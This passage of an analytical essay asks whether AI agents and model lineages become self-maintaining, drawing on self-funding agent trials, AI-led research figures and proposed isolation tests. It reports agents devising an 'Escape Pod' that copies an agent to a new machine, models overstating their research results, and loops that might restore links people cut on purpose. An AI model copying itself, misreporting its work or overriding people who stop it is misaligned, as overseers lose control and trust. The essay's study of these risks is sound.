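Hu and Rong (2025) report in *Spore in the Wild* that the original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, and that the next three generations had six, four and one members. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen descendants were gone. The original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

People supplied much of what kept these agents going. They bought the tokens, often out of excitement that had little to do with how the agents were built. Traders then began buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which left new agents without funds and broke the loop. The developers repaired it by rewriting the launch procedure twice. They could also terminate any agent with a kill switch, and X could suspend the accounts that the agents relied on for publicity.

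The developers' rule for death also makes the failures hard to interpret. An agent died on its fourteenth day if its tokens were worth less than the developers required, even if it could have paid for more computing. Any money it had left went into a common treasury. An agent's death therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it couldn't pay to keep itself running.

*OpenLife* tied survival more closely to running costs. Its six agents ran in the open world for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026. Each call to a language model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent with no budget left was operationally dead. The researchers removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Even so, no agent earned enough to keep going before a starting balance of $600 ran out. From May 9, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a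 day.

The agents did adapt to scarcity. One agent, sami, at first woke every five minutes, and its overnight wake-ups used most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. The agents also turned to more distinctive writing after their early mass posting drew little response. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. This was a third of one day's allowance and the first income any of the agents had earned on its own.

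*OpenLife* gives two reasons for the shortfall. The agents were much worse at finding problems worth solving for their own survival than at solving problems that someone set them. Websites also shut them out by asking for phone numbers and proof that the user is human. People therefore opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and built some of the tools the agents asked for. People could also halt any agent. Companies have since released better models than those *OpenLife* used, so a newer agent might earn more. But better models wouldn't remove the sign-up barriers. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a survey of groups of language-model agents, likewise argues that autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on a model's abilities.

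The agents also devised an emergency procedure they called Escape Pod. Once the group confirms that an agent's host machine has failed, an encrypted copy of the agent moves to another machine. This is the closest either trial came to a loop that restores a missing link, but someone would still have to provide the new machine.

Even if an agent like sami earned enough to cover its running costs, it wouldn't follow that a *model* maintained itself. Sami ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the files describing who it was and how it should act would work with other models. If Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.6, sami could in principle pay to use another company's model. The self-maintaining system would be the agent, with its memory, accounts and routines, and the model would be one of the supplies it bought.

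### Models that build models

The remaining loop has changed fastest. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing summarized in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Amounts of code don't show who decides what to build. Anthropic published a more useful figure that September, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, though people still supervise it. Anthropic also said that about 90% of the work involves "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close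 human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there in August. The 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is better evidence of a steep rise than of the exact share.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Sol thus did work in the training loop that engineers used to do, though Luna was not its successor.

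Tests of research ability have given mixed results. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions, when a human researcher had to choose the next step, and compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested models on a harder task. They had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their write-ups also overstated their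 results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

These results can both be right. Anthropic's experiment measured how well Claude chose a single step in research already under way, while Epoch AI's models had to come up with the idea and carry out the whole project. The models also differed, and one technique is a small sample. Together, the tests suggest that the models tested were better at individual steps of research than at a whole project.

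Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a language model is not the product of its own activity. This is still true of a model trained by another model, just as people are not the product of their own activity because their parents made them. It is becoming less true of a product line, whose models increasingly make one another. But a particular version gains nothing from helping to make others. If Claude stopped helping with research, its weights would not change, and it might stay in service longer because its replacement would arrive later. The company's staff could also take the work back, though they would do it much more slowly.

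The table compares the loops, with the robot's habit for contrast.

| Loop | Who produces the links? | Who sets the criterion? | Loss from stopping | Does the loop restore a missing link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's habit | The behavior and the nodes | Repetition, under the experimenters' rule | The habit fades | After some disturbances |
| User feedback | Users and the company | The company, influenced by users | None to the weights | Only if the company acts |
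| Revenue | Customers and the company | The company | The version's place on offer | Only if the company acts |
| Self-funding agents | Agents, developers, buyers and platforms | The developers | The agent's budget, then its operation | Developers made most repairs |
| Models building models | Models and staff | Staff, with growing help from models | None to the weights; slower successors | Agents repair some faults |

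### Whether closure is getting closer

A loop of models building models would be closed if the models, and whatever they controlled, did everything needed to keep it going. People who think this is approaching can point to the pace of change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human help, less than a year away.

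Claude's improvement at choosing the next step suggests that models may also be taking over some of the judgment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of directional decisions.

The opposing case is that automation changes who does the work without changing who sets the goal or can stop the work. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A small share of the decisions can matter more than all the others combined. If a person decides that the next model should be good at chemistry, and a thousand agents each make one decision about how to achieve that, the person has set the criterion for all of the agents' decisions while making about 0.1% of the total.

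Each side is largely right about a different question. METR's evidence is about who produces each link in the loop and how quickly, and AISI's is about the standard that models must meet. A company could automate every step of research and still choose what to train for, cancel the project or refuse to release the result. Models would then produce nearly everything in the research part of the loop, but the company would still set their standards, and chips, buildings and electricity would still come from outside. According to the institute's guide, progress in automating research could slow down as well as speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far such automation could go.

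The best reason to doubt the opposing case is that people may keep the right to judge but lose the ability. Epoch AI's models exaggerated their results, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have judged badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic already relies on its models' ratings to estimate how much of the research they lead. During the flattery episode, OpenAI had full authority over the release but trusted measurements that did not detect the problem.

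Anthropic seems to take the worry seriously. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lost control, and that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. But losing control of the criterion would not make it the model's own. If errors accumulated over ten generations until nobody could say what the latest model was aiming at, its criterion might belong to nobody. It would be the lineage's own, in the enactive sense, only if it followed from what the lineage needed to continue.

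### What would show that a loop had closed

Companies' published figures can't show whether a loop of use and retraining could become self-maintaining. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to release its measures regularly, but even a share of 100% would show only that Claude did all the research. An agent's profits aren't enough evidence either, since a vending machine can be profitable without maintaining itself.

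A better test would put a line of models in an isolated data center, with agents able to train new models, test them and repair the equipment. For several generations of models, people would supply only electricity, raw data and spare parts. They would then damage the loop, for example by deleting part of the training code or breaking the program that tests new models. If the agents repaired the damage and went on to produce working successors, the loop would have restored its own links. This would show closure of the software and the training, but not of the hardware, because the spare parts came from outside.

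To test the criterion, the experimenters could give the agents a target that would eventually ruin them, such as making each new model twice as large as the last. After enough generations, no model would fit on the available machines. Agents that kept to the target until the process stopped would be following someone else's standard. If they abandoned it in time, that would be some evidence that they had a standard of their own, provided nobody had instructed them to survive at all costs. Enactivists who reject goals installed by a designer would still want to know where the tendency to survive had come from.

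The experimenters should also swap in unrelated models of similar ability, to check whether the originals were more than replaceable parts of the data center.

Any test of this would have to happen in strict isolation. Outside a test, people sometimes remove a link on purpose, for instance by revoking an agent's access or canceling a training run. A loop that restored such a link would show closure by overriding the people trying to stop it.

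A self-maintaining habit would be much easier to look for, and a company could test for one with present models. It could repeatedly retrain two copies of a model, each on its own conversations, in a setup where dispositions fade unless use renews them. For several rounds, a filter would stop one copy from acting on a disposition, such as a fondness for puns. If the puns persisted in the unfiltered copy but didn't return in the other after the filter was removed, the disposition would have lasted because the model kept acting on it.
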